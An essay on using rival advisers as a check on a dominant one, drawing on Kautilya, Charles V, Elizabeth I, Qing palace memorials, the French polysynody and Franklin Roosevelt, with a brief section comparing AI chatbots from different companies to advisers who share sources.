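# Rival advisers as a check on a single dominant adviser, from royal councils to AI systems

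## What a second adviser can and cannot protect against

Divided counsel splits advice among several advisers so that none of them controls what the decision-maker learns. The decision-maker may be a monarch, a president, or a person typing a question to an AI system. Kings heard their ministers separately, the American president Franklin Roosevelt gave several subordinates the same job so that they would compete to inform him, and the political scientist Alexander George designed a system in which advocates of different options argue before a president. Each arrangement is meant to prevent the decision-maker from relying so heavily on one dominant adviser that no one else can correct the advice.

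People ask for advice because the adviser knows more than they do, and the same gap stops them from checking the answer. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this difficulty back to Plato, who wondered whether a layman could tell a real doctor from an impostor. An expert's argument rests largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth an outsider cannot assess. The outsider also can't easily tell how strongly those statements support the conclusion, so a sound recommendation and a bad one may look the same to the person who has to act on them. The sociologist Weber argued in *Bureaucracy* that a ruler facing a trained official is a dilettante facing an expert, whether the ruler is a king, a parliament or the voters. He added that officials tend to widen the gap by keeping what they know secret.

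### Three ways advice goes wrong

Suppose a minister of public works who is not an engineer must decide whether to approve a dam. His chief engineer recommends building it, and for years nobody else in the ministry has been able to follow her calculations.

She may make an honest error. She estimates the largest flood the dam will face from thirty years of river records, but those years happened to be dry, so she designs the spillway (the channel that carries off excess water) too small. She would correct the error if someone pointed it out. On the next project, she might just as easily be too cautious.

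An adviser may also have a slant, a consistent lean towards some conclusion that comes from interest, conviction or training. For example, an adviser on a proposed dam may have built dams all her life and believe in them. She takes the low figure where a cost is uncertain and the high figure where a benefit is uncertain. She tells no lies and could defend each choice, but as Goldman observes, interests and biases make advice less accurate even when the adviser is sincere. Asking her to do the work again would not help, because her new reports would also favour the dam.

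The remaining possibility is that the adviser deliberately withholds or distorts information. Test drilling has found porous limestone under the east bank, and she knows the reservoir could leak through it. She leaves the drilling report out of the minister's file because a contractor has promised her a job. Greater skill would only make the omission harder to spot.

In practice slant and concealment overlap, because a person who believes in a project finds reasons to leave things out. The distinction still matters because a competent recheck will catch a miscalculated flood estimate but may not reveal that a report is missing.

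### Four things a further adviser can do

The most obvious use of another adviser is to supply missing information. A geologist who has done her own drilling on the east bank can tell the minister about the limestone. She only has to know something that the chief engineer did not know or did not pass on, and she need not be cleverer or more honest than the engineer.

Additional advisers can also cancel out one another's errors. Suppose the minister asks three hydrologists for the peak flood, and they answer 4,000, 5,200 and 5,500 cubic metres per second. If the true figure is 5,000, their average of 4,900 is closer than any single estimate, because one estimate was too low and the other two were too high. If all three hydrologists had used records from the same dry decades, their estimates would all have been too low, and so would the average.

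A slant needs different treatment, and a second adviser can help expose it even if he has a slant of his own. A finance ministry official, who would rather keep the money in the treasury, asks why the chief engineer priced every uncertain item in her cost estimate at the bottom of its range. His own estimate may be no better than hers, but the minister now sees that her estimate involved choices that were hidden from him when she was the only adviser.

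Finally, another adviser can reduce dependence by making each adviser replaceable. If the minister hires a second engineer who could take over the dam project, the chief engineer can no longer get her way by threatening to resign, even if the second engineer never gives any advice. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argues that, in general, one party's dependence on another grows with how much it wants what the other can provide, and shrinks as it becomes able to get the same thing elsewhere. The other party's power is equal to that dependence. Weber found the same mechanism in officialdom, where a steady supply of people hoping for promotion lets a monarch replace inconvenient officials.

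Advisers who can be replaced may give better advice from the start. A chief engineer who knows that a colleague may reread the drilling results has less reason to hide them. The essayist and statesman Francis Bacon thought royal councils normally worked this way. In *Of Counsel*, he wrote that one counsellor "keepeth sentinel over another", so that word of self-serving advice commonly reaches the king.

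### Four conditions

A second adviser provides these benefits only if the advisers draw on different sources, have different interests, and cannot coordinate their advice beforehand, and if someone can judge between them.

Different sources matter because agreement is only informative if it could have failed to happen. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Hearing the guru's opinion from a hundred disciples gives a listener no more reason to accept it than hearing it once, and the same goes for a rumour that four people picked up from one source. Now suppose the second engineer agrees with his chief only some of the time, but is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. His agreement still adds no evidence that she is right. The minister needs a colleague who would be less likely to agree if she were mistaken. That colleague might have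 taken his own measurements, or he might have started from her reasoning, looked for objections she had not considered, and found that none of them held up. So a second adviser needs some independence from the first to be useful, but not complete independence.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to choose between them. But he denies that a wholly dependent opinion is always worthless, and says Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A dependent opinion might be worth something if, for example, the second engineer defers to his chief because he has watched her flood forecasts come true for twenty years. The minister then learns something about her reliability from his deference, but nothing new about this river, and if she has overlooked the limestone, the second engineer will have missed it too.

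A minister needs advisers whose interests conflict with each other's because he cannot be sure of finding one whose interests don't conflict with his own. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, made the absence of such a conflict the first requirement of a good counsellor, and a minister who could be sure of it might not need a second adviser. When the advisers' interests conflict, the finance official gains nothing by covering up the engineer's omissions. Neither adviser is neutral, though, and the truth does not necessarily lie halfway between their accounts.

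Some interests are also easier to see than others, and a minister might find out that an adviser has been promised a job. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because every outside expert the novice consults will share it. If all the country's dam engineers learned from the same textbook, ten of them may repeat the same slant. Advisers who disagree about everything else may also share a wish to stay in favour, so a minister who is known to want his dam may hear the case for it from all of them. Machiavelli devoted a chapter of *The Prince* to flatterers, and thought a ruler's only defence was to let people see that the truth does not offend him.

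Collusion undoes the arrangement more directly. If the geologist and the chief engineer agree over dinner to leave out the limestone, the minister has two advisers and one version of events. Bacon, in *Essays of Francis Bacon*, saw only two ways in which a council had ever robbed a prince of his independence: one counsellor grew too great, or several combined too closely. In Emerson's terms a coalition works by taking away the stronger party's alternatives, and the alternatives were what made each adviser replaceable. (Kautilya, an ancient Indian writer on statecraft, recommended three or four counsellors partly for fear that two would combine.)

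Advisers can come to agree without conspiring. Hobbes preferred to hear counsellors one at a time because in an assembly many of them go along with the others, either because they are swayed by someone's eloquence or because they are afraid of contradicting earlier speakers or looking slow. *Of Counsel* recommends hearing advisers both separately and together, because people speak more freely in private and more respectfully in front of others. The minister can get most of both benefits by collecting written opinions before his advisers meet.

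Someone also has to judge between the advisers, and this is the condition most in doubt. The minister wanted more advisers because he could not assess one, and now he has to assess several who disagree. Machiavelli thought a ruler without wisdom of his own had no hope of solving this problem. If such a ruler consults many people, he gets conflicting advice that he cannot reconcile, from counsellors who are each looking after themselves. If he hands everything to one very able man, he may be governed well for a while, until that man takes the state from him.

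A person who cannot judge the question may still be able to judge the advisers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes these as the two broad ways of deciding whom to believe, and calls settling the question oneself extremely unpromising because experts have the advantage of training. Goldman lists several kinds of evidence about advisers, including their credentials, their interests and, perhaps best of all, their records. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Similarly, the minister who cannot check a flood model can find out whether the chief engineer's last three dams leaked and whether they cost what she said they would. Checking records works where decisions recur and results show up soon. It works much less well for a spillway, which is built for a flood that comes once in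 a hundred years.

### Counting and contest

A decision-maker can use advice from several advisers in two basic ways: counting, which combines their conclusions by a vote or an average, and contest, which tests their reasons through argument and cross-examination.

Counting requires very little of the decision-maker. The minister who averaged the three flood estimates did not need to know any hydrology. The jury theorem, a classic result about majority votes, gives conditions under which a group will do better than its members. But counting relies entirely on the advisers being separately informed, and it can do harm when they are not, because five engineers repeating one mistake look like strong confirmation. For the same reason, Goldman argues that a smaller camp of experts can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and have reached their views more independently.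 A vote is also a poor defence against concealment, because four advisers who have not seen the drilling report can outvote the geologist who has.

A second adviser can win a contest with her rival, since one awkward fact may be enough. Hobbes valued private questioning because the listener can interrupt, object, and ask what the advice rests on. A contest also gives an outsider some evidence even when he can't judge the substance. In Goldman's example of a debate, one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while the opponent never answers hers. The listener cannot tell whether her answers are correct, but he may reasonably take the pattern as a sign that she knows more.

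Quick and fluent replies are only a weak sign of which adviser to trust, as Goldman concedes, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Hobbes went further and distrusted vehemence, arguing that a counsellor who presses his advice long and hard is mainly serving himself. The protection a contest offers therefore depends on the judge's competence rather than the advisers' independence. A minister who always sides with the best talker would do better to average the advisers' views.

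Averaging the advisers' estimates reduces scattered errors in a number, such as the peak flood, but does little about a bias they all share. Questioning is better at uncovering a hidden report or a string of convenient assumptions. The minister can do both by letting his advisers attack one another's reasoning and then asking each for a fresh estimate in private.

### AI systems as advisers

The newest kind of adviser is the large language model, the sort of program behind AI chatbots. Its developer first trains the program to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public internet. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program, often many billions of them, to improve its predictions. The trained program can plausibly continue almost any text. The developer then trains it further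 to be an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks, using examples of good answers, problems whose solutions a computer can check, and ratings of the model's own answers by people or other models.

A model of this kind can fail as the chief engineer did. It can state a falsehood because its training text was wrong about the subject or barely covered it. It can also acquire a slant nobody intended, since any bias in the text or the ratings may carry over into its answers. The user, like the minister, often asks because he does not know the answer.

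A user who wants a second opinion can put the same question to a panel of several AI systems and compare or combine their answers. People often call such systems independently developed, usually meaning only that they come from different companies, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. The companies compete and keep their most important code secret, but they draw on much of the same public text and use similar program designs and training methods, many of which they learned from the same published research. Some developers also train their models partly on text that another company's model wrote. The systems are like engineers from rival firms advising the minister who had studied the same textbooks and might well be working from the same river records.

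## How monarchs divided counsel

Monarchs depended on their ministers for news of armies, harvests and money. To avoid being misled, some rulers tried to choose carefully how many ministers to consult. Others kept rivals at court, collected private reports from officials who could not see one another's, or gave a minister's work to a council. Historians disagree about how much of this was deliberate, because a king whose advisers quarrelled may have planned it or merely tolerated it.

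### How many ministers to consult

The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on government (translated in 1915), contains an unusually detailed argument about how many advisers a king should have. Tradition credits the treatise to Kautilya, adviser to the emperor Chandragupta Maurya. Its chapter on council meetings (book 1, chapter 15) begins with the need for secrecy. Not even birds should be able to observe the king's deliberations, and anyone who discloses them should be torn to pieces. Kautilya lists drink, love and talking in one's sleep among the ways secrets get out. Every additional adviser therefore adds to the risk of a leak, and Kautilya quotes four earlier authorities who disagree about whether to accept that risk.

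Bharadvaja thinks the king should deliberate alone, because ministers have ministers of their own, who have others below them, and secrets pass down the chain. He thinks only the people who carry out a plan should hear of it, and only when they begin the work or after they finish it.

Visalaksha replies that nobody succeeds by deliberating alone. A king needs ministers because he has to act on things he cannot see, settle points that could go either way, and infer a whole situation from a part of it. He should listen to everyone and use any sensible remark, even a child's.

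Parasara objects that this collects opinions but does nothing to keep a secret. He suggests that the king describe an undertaking similar to the real one, ask what ought to be done if it turned out in a certain way, and follow the answer. For instance, a king who planned to attack his eastern neighbour could ask about a war in the west, and his ministers could not betray the real plan because they would not know it.

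Pisuna criticizes this scheme because ministers answer half-heartedly when asked about a remote or imaginary undertaking. He would have the king consult people competent to judge the particular work the king is planning. Kautilya rejects that too, saying such consultation has no end, presumably because each new task would call for new advisers.

Kautilya recommends that a king consult three or four ministers. He argues that a single minister may fail to reach a conclusion on a complicated matter, and acts wilfully because nobody restrains him. Two ministers may combine to overpower the king, or may fall out and put him in danger. With three or four, the king will come to no serious harm. With more than four, he reaches decisions with difficulty and can hardly keep them secret.

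Kautilya doesn't explain why the third minister makes so much difference, but a likely reason is that if the only two ministers conspire, nobody is left to tell the king. A third can expose them and may hope for a reward for doing so. He also helps when the other two quarrel, since the king can get advice from someone outside the dispute. Three ministers could also conspire, a possibility economists have since studied with formal models, but each would have to trust two people to keep quiet instead of one.

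These numbers are a rule of thumb. The king may consult one or two ministers, or none, if the place, time or nature of the work requires it. Kautilya also keeps a larger assembly alongside the inner group. Other schools fixed its size at twelve, sixteen or twenty members, but he would let it grow with the needs of the realm. In an emergency the king summons both bodies and does either what the majority suggests or whatever they say will lead to success, which leaves him free to overrule the majority.

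*Kautilya's Arthashastra* holds that even a well-educated king needs help, because "a single wheel can never move". He may question his ministers separately or together, and he should judge their ability by the reasons they give for their opinions. To prepare for this, he studies the science of government as a prince with both theorists and working politicians, and he continues to keep company with learned old men after his marriage.

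The same book also contains a dispute about whom to appoint, in which Parasara warns that a king puts himself under the control of everyone who knows his secrets. This is a second reason for the limit of four. A king who consults twenty ministers may avoid depending on any one of them, but he becomes a little dependent on all twenty because they all know his secrets.

The division of counsel in the treatise is certainly deliberate, but it is only advice. The treatise reports no king who tried three ministers and did better than a neighbour with two.

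### Rivals at court

In May 1543, the Emperor Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Low Countries and much of Italy, had to put such reasoning into practice. He was leaving Spain to fight the French, and his fifteen-year-old son Philip would govern in his absence. While his fleet was in the Catalan port of Palamós, Charles wrote Philip two long letters of instruction by hand. The historians Rachael Ball and Geoffrey Parker, who published the originals in *Cómo ser rey* (2014), conclude from the many corrections that he composed them alone and in secret.

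In the first letter, dated 4 May, Charles told Philip to urge his ministers to advise him in harmony and without passion. Philip was to read it in the presence of his tutor, Juan de Zúñiga. The second letter, dated 6 May, was for Philip only, and he was to keep it locked away and not let even his wife see it. In that letter, printed in Laiglesia's *Instrucciones y consejos del emperador Carlos V a su hijo Felipe II* (1908), Charles warned that his servants had split almost into factions, and that men who showed each other great affection in public did the opposite in private.

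Cardinal Tavera, the archbishop of Toledo, led one side, and Francisco de los Cobos, who handled much of the emperor's business and his finances, led the other. Charles explained that he had appointed both men so that Philip would not be left in the hands of either. He expected each to try to win the prince over and make himself necessary. He advised Philip to deal with many people and tie himself to none, even though relying on one man was more restful. Otherwise people would say that someone else governed him, and they might be right. The favourite would grow arrogant and make a thousand mistakes, and everyone else would have a grievance.

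Charles had not started this quarrel and did not want it to spread. He told Philip to let everyone know that he disliked factions and would not tolerate them. Charles was therefore using a rivalry he would have preferred not to have, and he hid that use from the rivals. The secrecy was useful because a minister who knew his enmity was valuable might have started to fake it.

The secret letter also helped Philip to judge between his advisers. Charles went through the ministers one by one and described the slant of each:

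- Cobos knew the emperor's affairs better than anyone and was loyal, but his wife accepted presents. Philip should use him, though never alone, and never with more authority than his instructions gave him. In finance Charles thought that Cobos and Zúñiga together would make a good mixture.
- Zúñiga leaned towards the cardinal's party and resented the rewards that Cobos had received. He would seem harsh, but only because everyone else around the prince was so eager to please.
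- The Duke of Alba, a great nobleman and general, would have joined whichever faction suited him. Charles kept him out of domestic government because he thought it dangerous to let great nobles in, but recommended him for war and affairs of state as the best man in the kingdom.

Few people who consult experts receive such a guide to the experts' interests. But it came from one man, and Philip could check his father's judgments no better than he could check his ministers. If Charles was wrong about Cobos, nobody could tell Philip, because nobody else was allowed to read the letter. Ball told the journalist García Calero, in *Lecciones secretas de Carlos V a Felipe II*, that the letters left a deep mark on Philip and that Philip cited them several times during his reign.

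The arrangement soon collapsed because the men in it were old. Tavera died in 1545, Zúñiga in 1546 and Cobos in 1547, which left Alba as the leading figure at Philip's court. Within a few years he had a rival. Ruy Gómez de Silva, later prince of Eboli, was the second son of a minor Portuguese nobleman and had come to Spain as a page. *The Courtier and the King* (Boyden, 1995) traces his rise from waiting on Philip at table to a ceremonial post whose holder slept in the prince's chamber and followed him almost everywhere. Philip could listen to both men. Alba might defy him, because he had a large political following and his own sources of power. Ruy Gómez could not risk doing so, because everything he had came from Philip.

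Boyden believes that Philip raised Ruy Gómez partly to counterbalance Alba, following his father's advice about great nobles. But Boyden also describes the adolescent Philip as lonely, surrounded by dour old men who reported on him to his father, and wanting a friend nearer his own age. The balance may have owed as much to affection as to statecraft. It was also fragile because one side depended on a single person. Two weeks after Ruy Gómez died in 1573, an observer at court wrote that the king confided in nobody and made decisions alone.

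Since the 1970s many historians have explained Spanish policy as a contest between the followers of Alba and Eboli. In this account, Alba's party wanted strong central rule and harsh measures against the revolt in the Low Countries, while Eboli's party respected local customs and preferred conciliation. These historians see Philip's decision to send Alba to govern the Low Countries in 1567 as a victory for the hard-liners, and his later replacement of Alba with milder men as a sign that the conciliators had recovered.

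Soen's *Philip II's Quest* tests this story against the appointments of governors in the Low Countries between 1559 and 1598, and finds that faction explains less than the theory's supporters suppose. Half of the ten governors who took office were members of the royal family, and they governed for about three-quarters of the period. Philip appointed Spanish noblemen mostly when he had run out of suitable relatives. The noblemen also pursued their own families' interests. Alba advanced his son, and his successor, Luis de Requesens, hoped to rescue his own son's marriage negotiations. The noblemen did not hold the opinions that the theory assigns to them, either. Philip had earlier sent the Duke of Medinaceli to replace Alba. Medinaceli is supposed to have been a conciliator, but he spent his first six months helping with the repression. Requesens may have supported a general pardon, but he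 had serious doubts about negotiating peace.

Soen accepts that the hostility between Alba and Eboli mattered, but notes that Philip tried to reconcile them before Alba left for the north, which would be surprising if he relied on their enmity. Her evidence is about appointments, so it cannot establish how much Philip learned from hearing both men at court. It does undermine the assumption that one adviser from each camp would give him both sides of every question. If coalitions formed case by case, as she argues, the two camps might agree on some questions.

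Elizabeth I of England has a stronger reputation than Philip for playing her advisers off against one another, largely because of Robert Naunton's book *Fragmenta Regalia*. Naunton, who had been secretary of state to her successor, wrote that she ruled mainly through factions, which she made, upheld and weakened as she saw fit. He was disputing the common opinion that the Earl of Leicester had been her one all-powerful favourite, and said that no favourite had held sway alone in forty-four years.

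To prove it he told a story about Bowyer, an official under the queen's orders to control entry to her private rooms. When Bowyer turned away one of Leicester's followers, Leicester called him a knave and said he would not keep his post for long. As the earl went in to see the queen, Bowyer stepped in front of him, fell at her feet, told her what had happened, and asked whether Leicester was king or she was queen. Elizabeth told Leicester that her favour was not reserved for him alone, that she would have "but one mistress and no master" there, and that he would answer for any harm that came to Bowyer. The story is more about access than factions. Elizabeth heard Bowyer's version because Leicester did not control who could reach her, and her threat made it safer for the next person to come forward.

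Naunton wrote in about 1632, a generation after the queen's death, and admitted that his knowledge of her times was somewhat lacking. As Mears recounts in *Courts, Courtiers, and Culture in Tudor England*, two influential historians of the early twentieth century nevertheless based their picture of a faction-ridden court on him and another near-contemporary, William Camden. Simon Adams later showed that Naunton and Camden had both modelled their accounts on Tacitus, the Roman historian of corrupt emperors and scheming courtiers, who had come into fashion in the 1590s. Adams examined how people at the time used the language of faction and whom the great men's followers served, and found no lasting factional struggle for most of Elizabeth's reign.

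The exception was the final decade of Elizabeth's reign, which Adams, in *Faction*, considers the time of the century's greatest faction struggle. Mears reports that Paul Hammer's study of the Earl of Essex supports this view of the 1590s and that Susan Doran has challenged it. Adams attributes the struggle partly to Essex's attempt to become the queen's leading councillor and partly to her weakening control as she aged. If he is right, factions were strongest when Elizabeth had the least control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she used them to maintain it.

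Adams's argument does not refute Naunton's narrower claim. Elizabeth could listen to several people without organising them into factions, and the absence of factions does not mean that Leicester was a dominant adviser. Historians have had a similar disagreement about her father, Henry VIII. Eric Ives thinks groups of courtiers could manipulate an impulsive king, whereas George Bernard thinks they could affect only his timing and tactics. Mears finds both positions too rigid and prefers Steven Gunn's suggestion that courtiers could persuade Henry on some occasions but not on others. The dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a ruler is using rival advisers or being manipulated by them.

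### Reports that bypass the ministers

Rivals expose each other only when one of them gains by it. Naunton tells another story about Elizabeth in which the great councillors all had the same reason to keep quiet. The Crown leased the right to collect customs duties to a contractor named Smith, who paid a fixed rent and kept whatever he collected above it. A junior customs official named Carmarden gave the queen a paper showing that the rent was far too low, and begged her to conceal his name. According to Naunton, Smith had bribed two or three leading councillors with £2,000 apiece, and the arrangement was costing the queen £20,000 a year.

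When the councillors heard of the paper, they strictly ordered that Carmarden not be let up the back stairs, the private way to the queen's rooms. Elizabeth eventually noticed he had stopped coming, guessed why, and sent for him. With her encouragement he pursued the matter, and within ten years Smith had to choose between doubling his rent and losing the contract.

A note in the margin of one manuscript names the councillors as Leicester, Burghley and Walsingham. Naunton's reliability is as doubtful here as elsewhere, but the names matter because older histories cast Leicester and Burghley as leaders of opposing parties. However bitterly they disagreed about foreign policy, neither could have revealed the bribes without ruining himself. The queen learned the truth from Carmarden, a man of much lower rank who had no share in the money. She was also lucky, since he might have lost his nerve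 and she might not have noticed his absence.

China's Qing emperors made this kind of private access a regular system. Ordinary reports from the provinces went through the Grand Secretariat, an office in the capital whose staff checked them and drafted replies for the emperor to approve. Many people therefore read a report before the emperor did, including friends of any powerful official accused in it. By the 1690s the Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1661 to 1722, was also receiving confidential letters, now known as palace memorials, which went straight to him.

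The first letters came mostly from trusted servants with posts in the provinces. Cao Yin, who managed the imperial silk works at Nanjing, reported on rainfall, rice prices and the conduct of local officials. The emperor opened each letter himself, wrote his comments on it in red ink, and returned it to the sender. He gradually allowed provincial governors and senior court officials to write to him in the same way.

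His son, the Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1722 to 1735, extended the privilege to many more people, including officials serving under the governors. He gave his correspondents locked boxes for their letters and warned them not to reveal the contents to one another. He also required them to return the letters bearing his red comments, which gave the palace a permanent record of what each had written.

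Suppose a governor is tempted to hide a bad harvest to avoid blame for the empty granaries. He knows the provincial treasurer and the military commander may also be writing to the emperor, but he doesn't know what they have written. If he reports a good harvest and either of them reports a bad one, the emperor will learn about both the hunger and the lie. The three could agree to tell the same story, but none of them could check that the others had kept to it. The governor may therefore tell the truth even if his colleagues never mention the harvest.

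Under this system, Yongzheng read dozens of memorials on many days and often worked on his replies late into the night. Nobody compared the reports for him, so he had to spot any contradictions himself. Because the letters were secret, an official accused by a colleague might never see the charge and so could not answer it. Correspondents could also learn from the emperor's replies what he liked to hear.

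The workload eventually led Yongzheng to rely on a few high officials for help with urgent and confidential business, the kind of dependence the letters had been meant to avoid. The Grand Council grew out of these officials' work, and under his successor it routinely handled palace memorials. The original division was almost certainly intentional. Kangxi may have begun using household servants for convenience, but Yongzheng's boxes and rules of secrecy make sense only as a way of keeping his informants apart.

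### Councils in place of ministers

Philip II divided business among institutions as well as people. After 1585 he had fourteen councils, with overlapping members and responsibilities. Macpherson (2000), reviewing Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*, describes the king as among the best informed of his time. He had maps, surveys and questionnaires from his territories. His couriers could cover 185 kilometres in a day, so European news often reached him well before it reached his opponents.

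He had more trouble deciding what to do with it. The councils duplicated one another's work, and none was responsible for the strategy as a whole. Philip insisted on taking every important decision himself and many unimportant ones, so papers piled up. He received such conflicting advice on the Netherlands that he complained of not knowing what was really happening there. One correspondent said it was his nature never to decide anything. Parker argues in his defense that he sometimes deliberately chose to do nothing, but Macpherson finds this too generous.

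Overlapping councils can give a ruler a second opinion. Franklin Roosevelt later created overlaps among his subordinates on purpose, but in Philip's government they look more like a by-product of administration, and Macpherson counts them among its faults. Philip also weakened any protection they gave him by increasingly choosing military subordinates who shared his views.

France tried something more radical in 1715, after Louis XIV died and left a five-year-old heir. The regent, Philippe d'Orléans, replaced the secretaries of state who ran the government departments with councils, a system contemporaries came to call the polysynody, from the Greek for "many councils". The first six dealt with war, the navy, foreign affairs, finance, religion and the interior, and a seventh, for commerce, followed in January 1716. The plan came largely from the Duke of Saint-Simon, who wanted the old court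 nobility to take power back from ministers he regarded as upstart commoners. Swann (2001), in *Politics*, places the polysynody in a wider aristocratic reaction against the "ministerial despotism" of the late king.

The regent, Orléans, gave good positions to his enemies and made sure that every court faction had a share. Dupilet, in *L'expérience de la polysynodie (1715-1718)*, counts 69 council places, of which 36 went to the military nobility and 33 to the nobility of the robe, families that had risen through legal and administrative office. Generals filled nine of the eleven seats on the war council, while experienced officials dominated finance. Officially, each council examined a question and its president took the result to the higher Regency Council, which made the decision.

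This design gave the regent less competing advice than the number of councils suggests, because each council had its own subject. The navy council could not tell him that the war council was wrong about the army. Any disagreement had to come from inside the council concerned, and the regent would learn of it only if the council's president told him or he read the minutes. Such minutes were new, since earlier governments had usually kept only the decisions. Dupilet thinks the councils recorded their deliberations probably so that the regent could justify himself later.

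Swann describes the councils as discussion chambers that prepared reports for the Regency Council, which held the real power. But the registers Dupilet studied show that the war council settled nearly half of its cases itself in 1716 and 1717. It sent few to the Regency Council in those years, and almost none by 1718. Increasingly, the president of a council met the regent alone at a fixed day and hour, and the two decided matters between them, a practice Louis XIV had also used. By the end of 1717 most files no longer went before the councils, so the regent was again hearing from only one man on each subject.

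Dupilet thinks the regent was behind this, because the presidents would not have dared to do it on their own initiative. By then the finance council had dealt with 5,500 cases in three years, the council for the interior with almost 5,000, and the war council with more than 2,500. Most concerned appointments, disputes, supplies or requests for tax exemptions, and the councils rarely discussed a major reform.

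When the councils took up larger questions, they gave critics of the regent, Orléans, a platform. Nobles used the council of foreign affairs to oppose his policies. He fell out with the Duke of Noailles, head of the finance council, by backing the Scottish banker John Law, whose scheme for a national bank and paper money collapsed in 1720. He also invited opponents of a papal decree against the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, to join the religious council in the hope of a compromise, but the two sides remained as far apart as before. Orléans found such objections a nuisance, though a ruler who wanted to test his plans might have valued them.

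Both historians think Orléans set up the councils mainly to secure his position. Louis XIV's will had limited his powers as regent, and he needed the Paris *parlement*, the kingdom's leading law court, to set it aside. He won its support by giving it places on the councils and restoring its right to object to royal edicts. The great nobles, who had started civil wars during earlier regencies, got offices and salaries that kept them busy and within sight. Dupilet concludes that Orléans never cared much for Saint-Simon's reform and emptied it of substance as soon as he could do without it. He abolished the councils in September 1718, without dissent according to Swann, and the secretaries of state came back.

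## Franklin Roosevelt's competitive staffing

Franklin Roosevelt, president of the United States from 1933 to 1945, often gave the same subject to two or more people and let them compete to inform him. The French regent, by contrast, had given each council its own subject, so no council could correct another. When Roosevelt took office, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and he responded by quickly creating many new agencies. Many reported directly to him and intruded on the work of the existing departments, as Hess and Pfiffner (2020) point out in *Organizing the Presidency*.

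Roosevelt had few staff to help him follow what all these agencies did. The journalist Joseph Alsop remembered two men who handled the press and the daily schedule, a group of capable secretaries, and nobody in the White House whose job was policy. Roosevelt made policy with his department heads and whichever advisers he favoured at the time. Those advisers could see him whenever they liked, but had no offices in the building.

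### How the method worked

Suppose Roosevelt wanted to know whether a farm programme was reaching poor tenants. He might ask both an assistant and an official in another department to find out, without telling either about the other. Meanwhile, he would ask a visiting senator, read letters from farmers, and talk to his wife Eleanor, who travelled constantly and told him what she had seen. When the assistant reported back, Roosevelt could compare the report with what he had learned from these other sources.

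One of Roosevelt's aides described the effect to the political scientist Richard Neustadt. The aide would work for days on a complicated question and bring the president a prized piece of information, but Roosevelt would already know it, along with something the aide had missed. Roosevelt rarely said where he had heard it. After this happened once or twice, the aide became very careful about his information. He was in much the same position as a Qing governor who did not know what his colleagues had written to the emperor.

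Roosevelt also left it unclear who was in charge of what. Government Executive's *Donald Trump and the Danger of Management 'Adhocracy'* (2017) quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who wrote that Roosevelt's favourite technique was to "keep grants of authority incomplete, jurisdictions uncertain, charters overlapping". When two officials each believed a decision was theirs, neither could overrule the other, so they had to take the dispute to the president.

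In late 1934, for example, Harold Ickes, who ran the public works programme, clashed with the housing administrator, James Moffett, over which of them should handle housing. According to TIME's *HOUSING*, the White House summoned both men to a three-way telephone call with Roosevelt, who was in Georgia, and they stomped out a few minutes later. Within an hour a presidential secretary issued a statement under both their names, saying that Moffett's agency would help people who could still borrow money and Ickes's would help those who could not.

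Neustadt thought such quarrels were worth having. He adds in *Presidential Power*, as quoted in Schaefer's *No Place for Amateurs* (2020), that Roosevelt tended to put people with clashing temperaments and ideas in charge of the overlapping organisations. The competition gave Roosevelt choices and alerted him to them early enough that he could put off deciding. An official with undisputed authority over housing could have made the decision alone, and the president might have heard about it only when something went wrong.

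*Approaches to Staffing the Presidency* (Neustadt, 1963) compares Roosevelt with John F. Kennedy and emphasises the president's personal aides. People close to a president are constantly tempted to pursue their own interests. Roosevelt therefore gave his aides recurring presidential tasks, such as speeches or appointments, and avoided giving any of them a whole field of policy. An aide with sole charge of farming would soon have had farmers' organisations as clients and could have become the dominant adviser on the subject. Kennedy later revived the use of general-purpose aides and, like Roosevelt, ran his own staff, but he was less inclined to set its members against one another.

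Schlesinger thought the rivalry also served to test people. A president who could not tell which of two officials had the better approach could "let them fight it out". Schlesinger admitted that this might be wasteful, but thought it prevented stagnation and drew bold, imaginative people into government.

### Ickes and Hopkins

The best-known of these fights began in the summer of 1933, when Congress voted $3.3 billion for public works and Roosevelt put Ickes, his secretary of the interior, in charge of the new Public Works Administration (PWA). Ickes already oversaw national parks, Indian affairs and much of oil policy, but TIME's *THE CABINET* reported that he cared most about public works. He was determined to prevent graft and insisted on sound plans, so projects moved slowly.

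Harry Hopkins, a former social worker, ran a separate agency that gave the states money for relief. The two men's official jobs differed, since Ickes built things and Hopkins supported people with no income. But Roosevelt expected both programmes to reduce the hardship of unemployment, and by autumn the PWA was clearly not going to create enough jobs before winter.

Macdonald (1939) recounts that on 8 November Roosevelt set aside $400 million of the PWA's money for a new Civil Works Administration and put Hopkins in charge of it. By January the new agency employed more than four million people, many of them repairing roads and schools. Roosevelt closed it in the spring because he worried about the expense, but he had learned that the government could hire people far faster than Ickes had. He could hardly have learned this from the PWA's own reports, which might have included a good reason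 for every delay.

Hopkins had good sources of his own. His accountants tracked what each state spent. TIME reported in 1934 that he employed a former journalist, Lorena Hickok, to travel the country and describe how relief was working. Hickok also travelled with Eleanor Roosevelt, so her observations could also reach the president through his wife.

In 1935 Roosevelt asked Congress for more money for work relief, eventually $4.88 billion. TIME reported at the time that the White House had first indicated that Robert Wood, a retired general who ran a mail-order company, would have the main say in allotting it. Ickes believed Roosevelt had promised him the job. When he read over breakfast that Hopkins would get it, he hurried to the White House and, according to TIME's *RELIEF*, demanded to know whether the president had gone back on his word.

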